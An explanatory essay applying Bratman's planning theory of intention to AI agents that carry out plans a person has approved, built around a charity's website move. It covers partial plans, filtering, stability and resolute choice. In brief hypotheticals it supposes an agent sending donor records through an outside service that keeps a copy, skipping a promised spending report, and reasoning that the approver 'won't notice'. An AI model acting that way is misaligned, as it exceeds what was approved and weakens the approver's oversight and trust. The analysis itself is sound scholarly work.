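# Partial Plans and the Planning Theory of Intention Applied to AI Agents

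## What a partial plan is, and what approving one involves

A partial plan is one that someone has adopted with some of its times, means or details still open. Most human plans are partial. People now also accept partial plans from AI agents, programs that draft a plan, show it to a person and then carry it out, filling in the gaps as they work. The planning theory of intention, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s, is an account of what it is to be committed to a plan with gaps. Applied to AI agents, it bears on how much of an agent's later conduct a person has agreed to by approving its plan.

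Suppose that a small charity asks an agent to move its website to a new host, the company whose servers will hold the site from then on. On Monday the agent proposes five steps, in this order:

1. Copy the donor records to the new host.
2. Rebuild the site there.
3. Test it.
4. Switch the web address to the new site on Saturday night.
5. Tell the staff.

The plan caps spending at £200. The approver, the person at the charity who reads the plan before the agent starts, accepts it.

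The plan does not specify how to move the records (by direct transfer between the two hosts, by download to the charity's own computer, or through an outside migration service), which of the new host's packages to buy, what software to rebuild the site with, or how closely the new pages must resemble the old ones. It sets no standard for passing the test, and it names Saturday night but no hour. The staff might hear by email or from their manager, before or after the switch. The plan does not address some matters at all, such as what happens to the old site and its copy of the donor records, or what the agent should do if the test fails on Saturday afternoon.

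### Intention and desire

The approver wants new photographs, a quicker donation page and a bill well under £200, but none of these reached the plan. They are desires, which she weighs when comparing her options. They can conflict, and she can drop one without breaking a resolution. An intention is a settled commitment to do something, and it shapes later reasoning, whereas a desire is only weighed. Before Monday, Saturday night was one of many possible times for the switch. Once it is settled, the agent can stop comparing nights and work out what has to be ready by Saturday.

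The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways philosophers talk about intention: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. The move involves all three. On Monday the agent intends to switch the address on Saturday, which is an intention for the future. It copies the records intentionally, with the further intention of rebuilding the site around them. The planning theory begins with intentions for the future because they have to last from the decision to the action and affect what the agent does in between.

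Several philosophers had proposed that an intention is just a combination of certain desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman rejected this view because human beings are planning creatures, who often settle in advance what they will do. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give his example of a video game. A player with a gun in each hand shoots at two targets, wins by hitting either, and knows that the game shuts down if he is about to hit both. He tries for each target, yet Bratman argues that he does not intend to hit both. It is a mistake to intend two things that cannot both happen, though people ordinarily want such things. According to the notes, intentions also settle choices between options that are equally good or hard to compare. If two hosting packages suit the charity equally well, its desires don't favor either one, so someone still has to choose.

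According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, philosophers widely hold that having an intention also requires one's beliefs to meet some condition. The approver may hope that the new site doubles donations, but if she has no idea how it could, it would be odd to call that her intention.

Sinhababu (2013) still defends the reductive view. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* concedes that critics have widely attacked the view for failing to explain basic facts about intention, and tries to explain those facts with desires and beliefs alone. This dispute is about what intentions consist of. Approved plans depend mostly on what intentions do, and intentions would still do the same things if they consisted only of desires and beliefs.

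### Gaps in time and gaps in means

Bratman (1987), the book that gave the planning theory its full form, treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action, which feed into further reasoning about what to do. Bratman, Israel and Pollack applied the idea to machines as early as 1988 in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, which specifies the reasoning component of an artificial agent. Its running example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The design treats an intention as whatever plays a certain part in the agent's reasoning, and doesn't require deciding whether a robot has a mind.

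They distinguish two ways a plan can be partial. A temporally partial plan covers some periods of time and not others. Their example is a person who plans to give a lecture, collect a book on the way back, attend a meeting and later fetch her child from school, but has not decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. The charity's plan has similar gaps. If the agent finishes testing on Thursday, the plan gives it nothing to do on Friday.

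Structural partiality matters more to their argument. A plan is structurally partial when the agent has settled on an end and left the means for later. For example, someone decides to pick up a book from the bookstore but puts off deciding which route to take and whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. "Copy the donor records" is partial in the same way, since it leaves the method open. So is the Saturday switch with no hour set. The missing hour may look like a gap in time, but the plan already schedules the switch for Saturday night, and choosing the hour is one of the decisions about how to carry it out.

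Agents leave such gaps in their plans for two reasons. The first is limited foresight. Agents do not know everything, and the world changes in ways they cannot anticipate, so a highly detailed plan for the distant future will often be of little use. On Monday the agent cannot know that the old donation form will not run on the new host, and a minute-by-minute script for Saturday night would rest on guesses about a site that does not exist yet. The second is limited time to reason. An ideal reasoner could compute the best available course at every instant, but a real one takes time to deliberate, and Bratman and colleagues point out that the longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its starting assumptions. They also argue that an agent should not constantly reopen its plans, because they would then save it no reasoning. A plan that has to last is safer if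 it leaves open the details that nobody can yet judge.

AI planning programs of the time already produced incomplete plans. NOAH, a planner from the 1970s, worked from the general to the particular, producing partial plans on the way to a complete one. Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent should instead start to act while its plan is still partial and fill in the rest as it goes. A present-day agent does this when it begins copying records before anyone has decided how to test the site.

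Their argument concerns a single agent that fills in its own plan. When someone else approves the plan, the gaps also let the agent make decisions under that person's approval. By Saturday, the agent will have decided whatever was open on Monday.

Bratman and colleagues also reserve the word "plan" for plans that an agent has adopted. They call a way of bringing something about a "recipe," and an agent may know many recipes it doesn't intend to use. The five steps on the approver's screen are a recipe until someone adopts them, which usually happens at approval. People disagree about whether the agent adopts the plan alone or together with the approver.

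### How current products present a plan for approval

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results in a loop. The tools are ordinary programs that open a web page, run a command or edit a file. The model writes the name of a tool and the input for it, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next action. GitHub describes its own coding agent as working step by step from a user's instruction until it determines that the task is complete. In Bratman and colleagues' design, adopted plans are stored separately, and a dedicated process checks new options against them. A language-model agent need not have either. Its plan may be one passage of text among thousands, and whether the model follows it has to be tested.

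Claude in Chrome is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that operates a web browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood at the end of August 2026, describes a setting called "Manually approve". With this setting, in the older version of the side panel, the agent turns the user's request into a plan that lists the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. The user can click "Approve plan", or click "Make changes" to reject the plan and ask for another. After approval the agent acts on its own, but it may visit only the listed sites unless the user grants more, and Anthropic promises that it will not depart from the plan without asking. Even when a step is in the approved plan, the agent still checks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information into a page, and it may not make purchases or permanently delete files at all. For the charity,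 the agent would have to ask again before entering donor details into a web form, and a person would have to pay for the hosting.

Anthropic is phasing out that arrangement for many users. On two of its paid tiers, the side panel already runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, and the company is extending this to others. The newer panel shows no plan in advance. By default, the agent keeps working while an automatic check reviews each action for safety. Under the "Manually approve" setting, the agent asks before each action.

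In January, GitHub (2026) announced a plan mode for Copilot CLI, a coding agent that programmers run from a terminal. The agent analyses the request, asks clarifying questions about scope and requirements, and builds a structured plan before it writes any code. A user who is happy with the plan can choose "Accept plan and build on autopilot". GitHub recommends granting all permissions at that point, and warns that this lets the agent make any change it considers necessary for the task, including altering and deleting files. If the user grants only limited permissions, the agent automatically denies itself anything that needs approval, and may not finish the task as a result. The user can interrupt the agent or cap the number of steps it takes. GitHub's instructions for autopilot contain no rule about departing from the plan. GitHub tells users that they need to trust Copilot to make reasonable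 decisions, and compares the mode to handing a task to a colleague and asking to hear when it is finished.

So approval does quite different things in two products with similar approval buttons. With the older Claude panel, approval sets boundaries, and the agent must check with the user before crossing them. With Copilot on autopilot, approval starts the work, and the permissions the user grants alongside it set the boundaries, which may be very wide. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user makes both decisions in a single answer. According to the company's *Choose a permission mode*, the user who approves a plan also chooses whether to review each edit by hand or let the agent proceed in an automatic mode, in which a second model blocks actions that go beyond the request.

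Even the rule that nothing happens before approval has exceptions. xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026) describes a coding agent that can edit only its plan file until the user approves, but cautions that the agent can still write to files through shell commands. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an office assistant, says that the assistant shows the user a preview of the content for approval before a sensitive action such as sending an email. A user who approves a finished email approves its details, which someone approving the plan step "tell the staff" cannot do because the email has not been written yet.

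### Three questions about an approved plan

People arguing about agents that "ignored the plan" often confuse three separate questions: what the agent is committed to, which refinements stay within the plan, and when the plan may be reopened.

Commitment concerns what the agent has undertaken, which might be the five steps as worded or the result they serve, a working site on the new host with the donor records intact. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, formally specify an agent's commitment to a goal by stating the conditions under which it can drop the goal. An agent that may drop "tell the staff" as soon as an email bounces has undertaken much less than one that may drop it only when the staff know or cannot be reached.

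An agent can be firmly committed to copying the records without it being clear which ways of copying them are acceptable. Refinement means filling in a partial plan with a sub-plan, a more detailed plan adopted later to carry out part of it. A direct transfer between the two hosts is a refinement of step one. Sending the records through a free outside service that keeps a copy also gets them to the new host, costs nothing and finishes well before Saturday. The approver would probably object, though the plan doesn't forbid it. Anthropic's promise about the older Claude panel is clear for websites, since the plan lists them, but someone still has to decide which details in the rest of the approach count as a departure.

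Reopening comes up when the agent has reason to doubt something the plan already fixes. Suppose the switch is planned for Saturday night, and on Friday the agent learns that the new host will be doing maintenance then. Moving the switch to Sunday would change the plan rather than fill a gap in it, because the plan already sets the night. The agent reconsiders when it reopens a settled question, and revises if it then changes the plan, so it may reconsider Saturday and keep it. A rule about reopening has to cover both steps and who may take each one. The agent might be free to reconsider Saturday whenever it likes but need the approver's permission to change the night.

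There are four views of how a plan constrains an agent. On the planning theory, an adopted plan governs the agent's later reasoning. The agent fills in the plan under norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability, and normally drops options that conflict with it. On the shared-intention view, approval makes the plan joint, so the agent's sub-plans must also fit the approver's. On the permitted-executions view, an approved plan defines a set of allowed executions, each a complete sequence of actions that would carry out the plan. Refining the plan may only narrow that set. Defenders of free replanning regard the plan as guidance, which the agent should replace whenever it finds a better plan.

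## How an adopted plan limits later choices in the planning theory

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. He gives two reasons. First, deliberation takes time and effort, so deciding in advance lets people think when they have time and act later, when they may not. Second, people have to coordinate with one another and with their own actions at other times. For example, once the switch is scheduled for Saturday night, the approver can arrange for someone to check the site on Sunday morning.

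An adopted plan limits later choices only if the agent reasons from it. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has planned to attend a meeting at a certain hour. She works out how to get there in time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. She does this without weighing the merits of the meeting again.

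An intention therefore affects which options an agent weighs, rather than being weighed alongside cost and convenience. Bratman calls reasons of this kind framework reasons. In his example, he has decided to fly home on Sunday evening and needs to get from his hotel to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he plans to see an old friend then. He can still take a cab or a bus afterward, and he chooses between those based on his desires, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

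### Consistency, agglomeration and means-end coherence

An agent's plans are consistent if it could carry them all out in a world where its beliefs are true. Plans can fail this test by conflicting with each other or with a belief. The agent would be inconsistent if it planned the switch for 11 p.m. on Saturday while believing that the new host goes down for maintenance at 10 p.m. If it had never heard of the maintenance, its plan would be consistent but would still fail. Because the norm concerns how an agent's plans and beliefs fit together, an agent with false beliefs can satisfy it.

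The norm of agglomeration requires that a person be able to combine all her intentions into one intention that she could achieve. Each intention must be possible on its own, but that is not enough, because she may still be unable to achieve them together. Desires may conflict and do not have to meet this requirement.

Whether two plans conflict often depends on how much detail the agent has filled in. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch and also to buy a book. If she plans to pay for the book in cash, the two plans are inconsistent. If she hasn't decided how to pay, they can be consistent, because she could use a credit card. Partial plans are therefore less likely to conflict than detailed ones, and each detail an agent settles can rule out options elsewhere. An AI agent that chooses its server, tools and software early has far fewer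 options later.

Means-end coherence, by contrast, requires an agent to fill in its plan over time with sub-plans at least as extensive as it believes are needed to carry the plan out. On Monday, the agent can coherently leave the method of testing open. Suppose it believes that a proper test takes a full day. If by late Friday night it still intends to test the site and switch on Saturday but has no plan for testing, its plans are incoherent. It could fix this by starting the test at once or by giving up the Saturday switch. The norm forbids keeping the end without adopting the means, but does not determine which of the two the agent should change.

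In a lecture abstract, Bratman (2016) classifies consistency and means-end coherence as synchronic norms, which apply to an agent's plans at one time. Stability, the norm against reopening settled plans without sufficient cause, is diachronic, meaning it applies across time.

### How the 1988 design turns a partial plan into action

The 1988 paper by Bratman and colleagues describes how a machine could reason under these norms. Its agent stores beliefs, desires, adopted plans and a library of recipes. A means-end reasoner, an opportunity analyzer, a filtering process and a deliberation process operate on these.

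The means-end reasoner proposes sub-plans that would complete each partial plan. It may propose several for the same end, such as going to the library or going to the bookstore for someone who intends to read a certain book. It can run at any time, but it has to run once a plan is in danger of becoming incoherent. For the charity, it might start with step one and propose two ways of copying the donor records, a £60 migration tool and a slow but free manual download. For the rebuilding in step two, it might propose two of the host's packages, a £150 server and a £90 one.

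Other options come from the opportunity analyzer, which reacts to changes in the environment. These options need not be means to anything the agent already intends. For example, a rival company might offer free hosting to charities on Wednesday. The agent was not looking for such an offer, but it is relevant to the approver's desire for a low bill.

The compatibility filter then compares all of these options with the plans the agent has already adopted and keeps only the compatible ones. It removes the free hosting because the agent plans to move the site to a different company. A separate mechanism, the filter override, can let an incompatible option through and reopen the plan if the option meets certain conditions.

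Deliberation comes last. The agent weighs the surviving options against each other in light of its beliefs and desires, and forms a new intention. This intention joins the agent's plans, so the filter will check later options against it too.

The spending cap shows why that last detail matters. Taken alone, the £150 server fits within £200, and so does the £60 tool. Together they cost £210. Here are the four combinations:

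| Server | Way of copying the records | Total cost | Within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150 | £60 tool | £210 | No |
| £150 | Free download by hand | £150 | Yes |
| £90 | £60 tool | £150 | Yes |
| £90 | Free download by hand | £90 | Yes |

If the agent chooses the server first and settles on the £150 one, it has £50 left. When it turns to copying the records, the filter rules out the £60 tool, so the agent downloads them by hand. If it chooses the tool first, it has £140 left, so the filter rules out the larger server and the charity gets the £90 one. In both cases the agent satisfies every norm and stays within the cap, and it never has to compare the tool with the server.

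Two agents with the same approved plan, beliefs and desires can end up buying different things because they made the decisions in a different order. This is a drawback of filtering, since an agent that compared all four combinations at once could pick the one it liked best. The 1988 design allows this comparison, because the means-end reasoner could propose "the £90 server and the £60 tool" as a single sub-plan. But with twenty open details instead of two, there can be thousands or millions of combinations, and the agent has limited time. Bratman and colleagues accept some worse choices in exchange for far less reasoning.

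For the same reason, the filter must take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Checking a price against a remaining budget takes one subtraction. Checking for clashes in time is also tractable, and Bratman and colleagues suggest a filter that rules out exactly those options that overlap inappropriately with actions the agent already intends. Many other conflicts are harder to detect. For example, the agent may have to try the £60 tool to find out whether it works with the software chosen for the new site. Bratman and colleagues therefore allow for imperfect filters. A "leaky" filter sometimes lets through incompatible options, and a "clogged" one sometimes blocks compatible options. If the agent believes that the tool costs £40 when it costs £60, the filter will let it through after the purchase of the £150 server, and buying it will put the charity £10 over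 the cap.

An agent sometimes has to give up part of its plan because it comes to believe that part is no longer possible. Its next step depends on what that part was for. If the £60 tool goes off sale after the agent has adopted it, the agent still intends to copy the records, so the means-end reasoner looks for another way to do it. If the abandoned plan served no larger intention, the agent still has the desire that led it to adopt the plan, and may act on that desire if an opportunity comes up.

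The paper gives a high-level specification. In its conclusion, Bratman and colleagues list procedures that still need to be designed, including ways to detect threats to means-end coherence, monitor existing plans as beliefs change, and check options for compatibility. These are large parts of what an agent needs to follow a plan. The paper makes a good case that a reasoner with little time should filter its options, but it reports no experiment with a working system, so it doesn't show how well any particular filter would work.

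### Intended and merely expected effects

An agent expects many results of its actions that it does not intend. For example, an agent that moves a charity to a rebuilt website may know that the new page arrangement will break links in the charity's old newsletters, without intending to break them.

Bratman and colleagues' account of how plans work in reasoning gives a way to tell whether an agent intends to break the links or merely expects them to break. An agent that intends something has to work out how to do it. If the agent intended to break the links, it would make sure they broke, and if some still worked on Sunday, it would look for another way to disable them. If it merely expected them to break, it would have no reason to do anything if they kept working.

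An intention also rules out options that conflict with it. The agent could set up redirects, rules that forward visitors from the old page addresses to the new ones. If the agent intended the links to break, perhaps to force donors onto the new donation form, redirects would conflict with its plan, and it would reject them. If it only expects the links to break, redirects are compatible with everything it has adopted, so it can consider them and use them if they seem worth the trouble.

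An expected effect does constrain planning, because plans must fit the agent's beliefs. While the agent believes that the old links will stop working, it can't consistently plan to send donors to a page through one of them next week. But the effect constrains planning only as any other believed fact does, and the agent isn't committed to keeping that fact true. If the agent decides to set up redirects, it stops believing that the links will break, and the constraint goes away.

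This gives a way to test whether an agent intended an effect without relying on what the agent writes about its aims. Observers can check what the agent does when the effect fails to occur, and whether it turns down options that would have prevented the effect. The distinction also matters in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that intention has a part in the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to aim at the same harm.

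The approver could perhaps have foreseen the broken links, since she knew the agent was going to rebuild the site and rebuilding a site often breaks old links. On the planning theory, it doesn't follow that she intended the links to break or that the breakage was part of the plan she approved. If the agent sets up redirects to prevent it, the agent doesn't depart from the plan. And if she asks for working links on Tuesday, she isn't reversing anything she settled on Monday.

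It also doesn't follow that she has no responsibility for the broken links. People are responsible for many things they foresaw but did not intend. Someone who approves a plan knowing that it will take the site offline for an hour has little ground to complain about the outage. Her position is different if the effect comes only from the agent's choice of method, as with the free outside service that copies the donor records and keeps a copy for itself. She might have known that such services exist, but she did not settle on using one by approving "copy the donor records". How much she has accepted in either case depends on how likely the effect was, what she knew, and how easily the agent could have avoided it. The norms on plans do not cover these questions.

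The filter compares options only with the agent's beliefs and adopted plans, so an option with a bad side effect will pass if it conflicts with neither. Whether the agent then rejects the option depends on how much weight it gives the side effect in deliberation. If the approver wants more protection, she needs to make her concern a term of the plan, as she did with the £200 cap. A term such as "No outside company may keep donor records" would rule out the free service before the agent weighed how cheap and quick it was.

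### Whether coherence is a separate requirement

Some philosophers deny that these norms are requirements in their own right, which an agent breaks whenever its plans don't fit together. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) traces an early version of this challenge to Hugh McCann in 1991 and its later development to Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, starts from two thoughts that seem to conflict. A would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone by making the killing his goal. But if he has that goal and fails to take the steps he knows it requires, he is irrational in the same way as someone who does the same with a worthy goal.

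Raz explains the case of the murderer by separating reasons from goals. Under what he calls the facilitative principle, someone who has an undefeated reason to do something has reason to follow any one of the available plans that would make it possible. This reason comes from the value of what the plan leads to, and it exists whether or not the person has adopted the goal. He imagines Annabel, a mother who cares only about her career and does not make it her goal to feed her two-year-old properly, but who still has reason to buy food. By the same argument, the charity's agent has reason to buy a server because moving the site is worth doing. If the move were pointless, approval of the plan would not create a reason to spend the money.

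Raz agrees that someone who bungles the pursuit of an end has gone wrong, but denies that this is a special kind of failure. A teacher may be weak-willed if he believes that he ought to comment on his students' essays and doesn't, or if he believes that he ought to care about teaching well and doesn't. In the first case he has failed to take the means to an end, and in the second he has failed to adopt one, but Raz thinks that both fall short of the same standards. Chronic indecision can also stop people both from choosing goals and from pursuing them. Raz concludes that no distinct set of standards governs reasoning from ends to means.

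Raz also doubts that inconsistency gives anyone a reason to change anything. If three of a person's beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but she can't tell which from the contradiction alone, and giving up all three might mean losing two true ones. He extends the point to intentions, supposing that logical principles apply to them at all. An agent that notices it intends to buy both the £150 server and the £60 tool learns that it can't buy both within the cap. To decide which to give up, it has to look at the reasons for each.

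This is true, but it is compatible with the planning theory. Under the 1988 design, the purchase the agent has already adopted normally stays because of stability and the filter. Consistency was never meant to settle the choice between the tool and the server. Raz is also closer to Bratman than the title of his paper suggests. Both deny that having an end is in itself a reason to take the means, and Raz says that he follows Bratman in tracing the failure to a fault in how the agent's mental processes work. Raz also allows that a goal can change a person's reasons by meeting a condition that a reason depends on. For example, adding a rare stamp to a collection matters to a stamp collector, provided that collecting is worthwhile.

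*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of Kolodny's worries about coherence in general. If each of someone's intentions is well supported, it is hard to see what reason she has to make them fit together beyond what Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness". If one of them is badly supported, she already has a reason to drop it.

Bratman's original reply was pragmatic. He argued that following the norms generally helps people with limited time and knowledge get much of what they care about. That justifies the habit, but insisting on a useful rule when breaking it would do no harm looks like what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship. Suppose the agent intends to buy both the server and the tool, and the shop that sells the tool closes for good before the conflict can matter. The general usefulness of consistency doesn't explain what was wrong with the agent's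 plans in this case.

Bratman therefore came to hold that the pragmatic reasons need a supplement, which he finds in self-governance. Peter Stone, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), explains that only some of a person's many passing thoughts and impulses "speak for" her, and that none can unless she has a reasonably coherent practical standpoint. If she intends two things that can't both happen, neither intention represents where she stands more than the other. Bratman's earlier essay *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* presents this idea as an answer to Raz and Kolodny, arguing that there is normally a reason of self-governance to conform to the norms even in the particular case.

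The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, his summary of the 2018 book, places his position between the "myth theory" of Raz and Kolodny and cognitivism, which holds that the norms on intentions are really norms on beliefs. A cognitivist might hold that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, so inconsistent intentions come with inconsistent beliefs. Bratman concedes that the force of his self-governance argument depends partly on people having the end of governing themselves over time, and that this end, though deeply entrenched, is contingent.

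That concession matters for AI agents because a program that copies donor records may have no end of governing itself, in which case the supplementary reason does not apply to it. The pragmatic argument still applies, because the program also has limited time and has to coordinate its steps. In 1992 Bratman conjectured that designers of artificial planners might need a more thoroughly pragmatic approach than a theory of human rationality does. The approver also has an interest, since her charity pays if the agent's purchases come to £210. Her complaint would be about the money, so it would still hold even if Raz and Kolodny were right about coherence.

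Stone thinks the supplement is unnecessary, for a different reason. If someone claims that she intends to become a lawyer, knows that she must go to law school, and has no intention of going, he would ask whether she was joking. On his view, intentions exist to bring coherence to action, just as beds exist for sleeping on, and a state of mind that fails badly enough at this is not an intention. If an agent lists "tell the staff" in its plan and never takes a step towards telling them, Stone's view implies that it probably never had that intention. Coherence is then useful evidence of whether a stated plan is real. But people sometimes intend things and fail to follow through, and the argument works only for severe failures.

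In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues that intentions should have a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality, and that philosophers should give the main role back to actions. An approver who cares only about the final bill might agree with him, but she still has to decide on Monday, before there are any actions to judge.

### Consistency when the outcome is uncertain

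An argument from 2018 starts from Bratman's reason for the consistency norm, that planning has to coordinate action, but concludes that the norm is mistaken as it stands. Intentions coordinate action by directing an agent towards some options and away from others, so what matters is whether the agent has an option that serves all of its intentions as well as possible. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, knowing whether the intentions could all succeed is not always enough to tell whether the agent has such an option.

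Suppose that on Thursday evening the agent has time to move either the photo archive or the events calendar by the ordinary method. It could instead try an experimental bulk transfer, which will either move both or crash and move neither. The agent intends to move the archive that evening and also intends to move the calendar. These intentions are consistent, since the bulk transfer might succeed, and they agglomerate. But the only way to guarantee that the archive moves is to use the ordinary method for it, and the same is true of the calendar. No single option is best for both intentions, so the agent is stuck even though it has satisfied the norm.

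An agent's intentions can also be inconsistent without ever causing trouble. Suppose that the new host gives each new customer either free backups or extra storage, at random. The agent intends to get the backups and intends to get the storage, knowing that it will get exactly one of them. These intentions are inconsistent, but signing up is the best way to pursue each of them.

The proposed replacement for consistency, practical consistency, requires an agent to have at least one available option that is optimal for all its intentions. An option is optimal for an intention if it guarantees the intention's success or, when no available option does, if it leaves success possible. The new norm is stricter than consistency in some cases and looser in others. It permits the intentions about the free gift, which consistency forbids, and forbids the intentions about the archive and the calendar,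 which consistency permits.

Bratman can reply that the free gift case has the same structure as his video game, so the agent is trying for both gifts and intends neither. The disagreement is then over whether trying to get something by luck counts as intending to get it. This reply does not work for the archive and the calendar, where the agent can make sure of either one.

The change affects only some approved plans. If an agent's intentions concern only its own actions, and each is possible on its own, then they are practically consistent exactly when they could all succeed together. Buying a server and buying a tool are both the agent's own actions, so the two norms give the same result in the £210 case. They give different results only when the plan commits the agent to outcomes it can't fully control, such as getting both the archive and the calendar transferred in one evening.

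### Whose plans the filter checks

Suppose the approver has also scheduled an email for 9 p.m. on Saturday, asking every donor to give through the website. The approved plan sets no hour for the switch, and the agent chooses the same time because it expects few visitors then. Each of them has consistent plans, but together those plans send several hundred people to a donation page just as it goes offline.

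The agent's filter could not have caught this, because it compares options with the agent's own plans and beliefs, and the agent didn't know about the email. Knowing about it might not have helped. The agent treats a belief about what the approver will do as another fact about the world, which rules out an option only if that option would then conflict with the agent's plans. The agent plans to switch the address but has no plan about whether donors can give money at nine o'clock, so it could know about the email and still consistently choose nine o'clock.

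Bratman counts social coordination among the main purposes of planning, and in his example, the flight has to fit his wife's plan to meet him when he lands. But the norms of consistency and means-end coherence apply to one agent's plans at a time. The shared-intention view adds a requirement that both parties' sub-plans fit together. Without that requirement or something like it, the agent has no duty to ask the approver what she is doing on Saturday night.

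## When a settled plan may be reopened: stability against free replanning

A filter that drops every option that conflicts with a plan protects bad plans as well as good ones. Suppose the charity's agent has copied the donor records to the new host by Wednesday, then finds another hosting company that charges £60 less and loads pages faster. Bratman holds that an agent should often not weigh news like this, even in some cases where weighing it would have changed the plan. On the free-replanning view, having adopted a plan on Monday gives the agent no reason to prefer it on Wednesday.

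### Bratman's argument for stability

A person who has settled on a plan normally doesn't reconsider it unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and Bratman counts this resistance as part of what makes a state of mind an intention. She has to reconsider if she learns that she can't do what she planned, because it is irrational to intend what one believes to be impossible, but she can normally keep to the plan if she only learns of another reason for it. Many discoveries fall between these cases. In Bratman's example, someone who has chosen the theater over a piano concert finds at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can afford them, or learns on the way that a string quartet is also playing that evening.

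The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment about which action looks best given what one knows so far. If that is all an intention is, there is no reason to keep it once the facts look different, and the theatergoer should reconsider at the door. Free replanning applies the same idea to agent design.

Bratman objects that reconsidering an intention takes time and effort, and takes more as other plans come to depend on it. By Wednesday the charity's agent may have bought a server and written pages for the software that runs on it. To compare the two hosts properly, the agent would have to plan a move to the other host and check that plan against everything it has arranged since Monday.

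He therefore asks two separate questions about a piece of news: whether reconsidering would change the plan, and whether the change would be worth the cost of reconsidering. Suppose the cheaper host would leave the charity £20 better off after paying for a second copy of the records, but working this out would take £30 worth of the agent's time. The agent would switch if it reconsidered, but it does better not to reconsider. If it had no plan on Wednesday, it might reasonably choose the cheaper host, but because it settled the question on Monday, it can reasonably keep its original choice.

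An agent usually can't tell which of these situations it is in without doing much of the reasoning it hoped to avoid. Bratman's answer is that people rely on habits of noticing some changes and ignoring others, mostly without deliberating. Such a habit is reasonable if, over the long run, it can be expected to help the person satisfy her rational desires well enough. Not reconsidering on a particular occasion is then reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit. Bratman calls this a two-tier account.

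Habits also affect what people are willing to do. Someone who knows that a friend rarely cancels will go out of her way to keep a lunch appointment with him. A person who knows that she finishes what she starts has more reason to make sacrifices early in writing a book. Likewise, an approver who expects the agent to keep to Saturday can book a volunteer for Sunday's check of the site. This benefit would exist even if reconsidering the plan took the agent no time or effort.

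### McClennen's stricter rule

A habit that is good in general can be bad on a particular occasion, and the agent may be able to see this. Bratman's account of stability is then open to Smart's charge of rule-worship, as his pragmatic defence of consistency was. Bratman responds by restricting the account so that habits decide only the cases that are not obvious. If it is obvious to someone that reopening the plan would be better, even allowing for the drawbacks of reopening it, she has to reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment.

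In a 1990 book on choices that unfold over time, Edward McClennen defended a stricter rule that he called resolute choice. His argument uses a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make her ill but won't kill her. A machine tests whether she has the intention and can act on it, and if she passes, she gets the money in the morning. By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, and drinking can only make her sick. If she is the sort of person who will then decide not to drink, she can't carry out the intention, so she fails the test.

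McClennen advises adopting a policy of sticking to such plans, and then drinking. He argues that Bratman's own premises support this, because Bratman counts the benefits of coordination in favour of stable habits, and the person at midnight has to coordinate with herself the next afternoon. Bratman agrees that coordination brings benefits beyond the reasoning it saves, but his restriction still applies because, in the afternoon, she would obviously do better not to drink.

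An approved plan can have the same structure. Suppose the approver gives the agent access to the charity's bank card on Monday only because it agrees to write her a detailed report of every purchase on Sunday. By Sunday the agent has finished buying things, so writing the report would take time without helping to move the site. An agent that cares only about moving the site, and that reconsiders whenever reconsidering is obviously better, will skip the report, while a resolute agent will write it. If the approver could tell them apart in advance, she would give the card only to the resolute one. Whether the agent also owes her the report is a separate question about the obligations between them.

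Bratman thinks resolute choice is wrong for people because it is inconsistent to justify one's habits by their results and then ignore an overwhelming argument from results when acting. A machine's designer can compare policies by their long-run results and build in the best one, without ever having to resist an argument about a particular case. Bratman therefore conjectured that resolute choice may suit artificial planners. A policy chosen this way might still require the machine to reconsider in obvious cases, but only if that requirement improves the results.

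The conjecture suits a machine that simply runs its policy better than it suits a language-model agent, which can generate an argument that the reason for its policy does not apply today. If its instructions are to keep to the plan because the approver relies on it, the model may generate the argument that she is on holiday and won't notice. The designer can choose the policy without facing Smart's problem, but may have to keep the model from using such arguments to abandon the policy.

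### The filter override

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a filter override mechanism that implements the habit of reconsidering, but they did not specify which incompatible options it should let through to deliberation.

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani takes up that unfinished part of the design. He begins by requiring that an override, like the filter, take less computation than deliberation. So the override has to be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would conclude. If it always let through exactly the options the agent would go on to choose, the agent would have no need to deliberate.

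Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, tested an early override in a simulation. Their agent moves around a grid, one square at a time, and pushes tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Each hole is worth points, and holes appear and disappear as the agent works. In the simplest version, the agent deliberates by picking the hole worth the most points. In another, it divides each hole's points by its own distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs.

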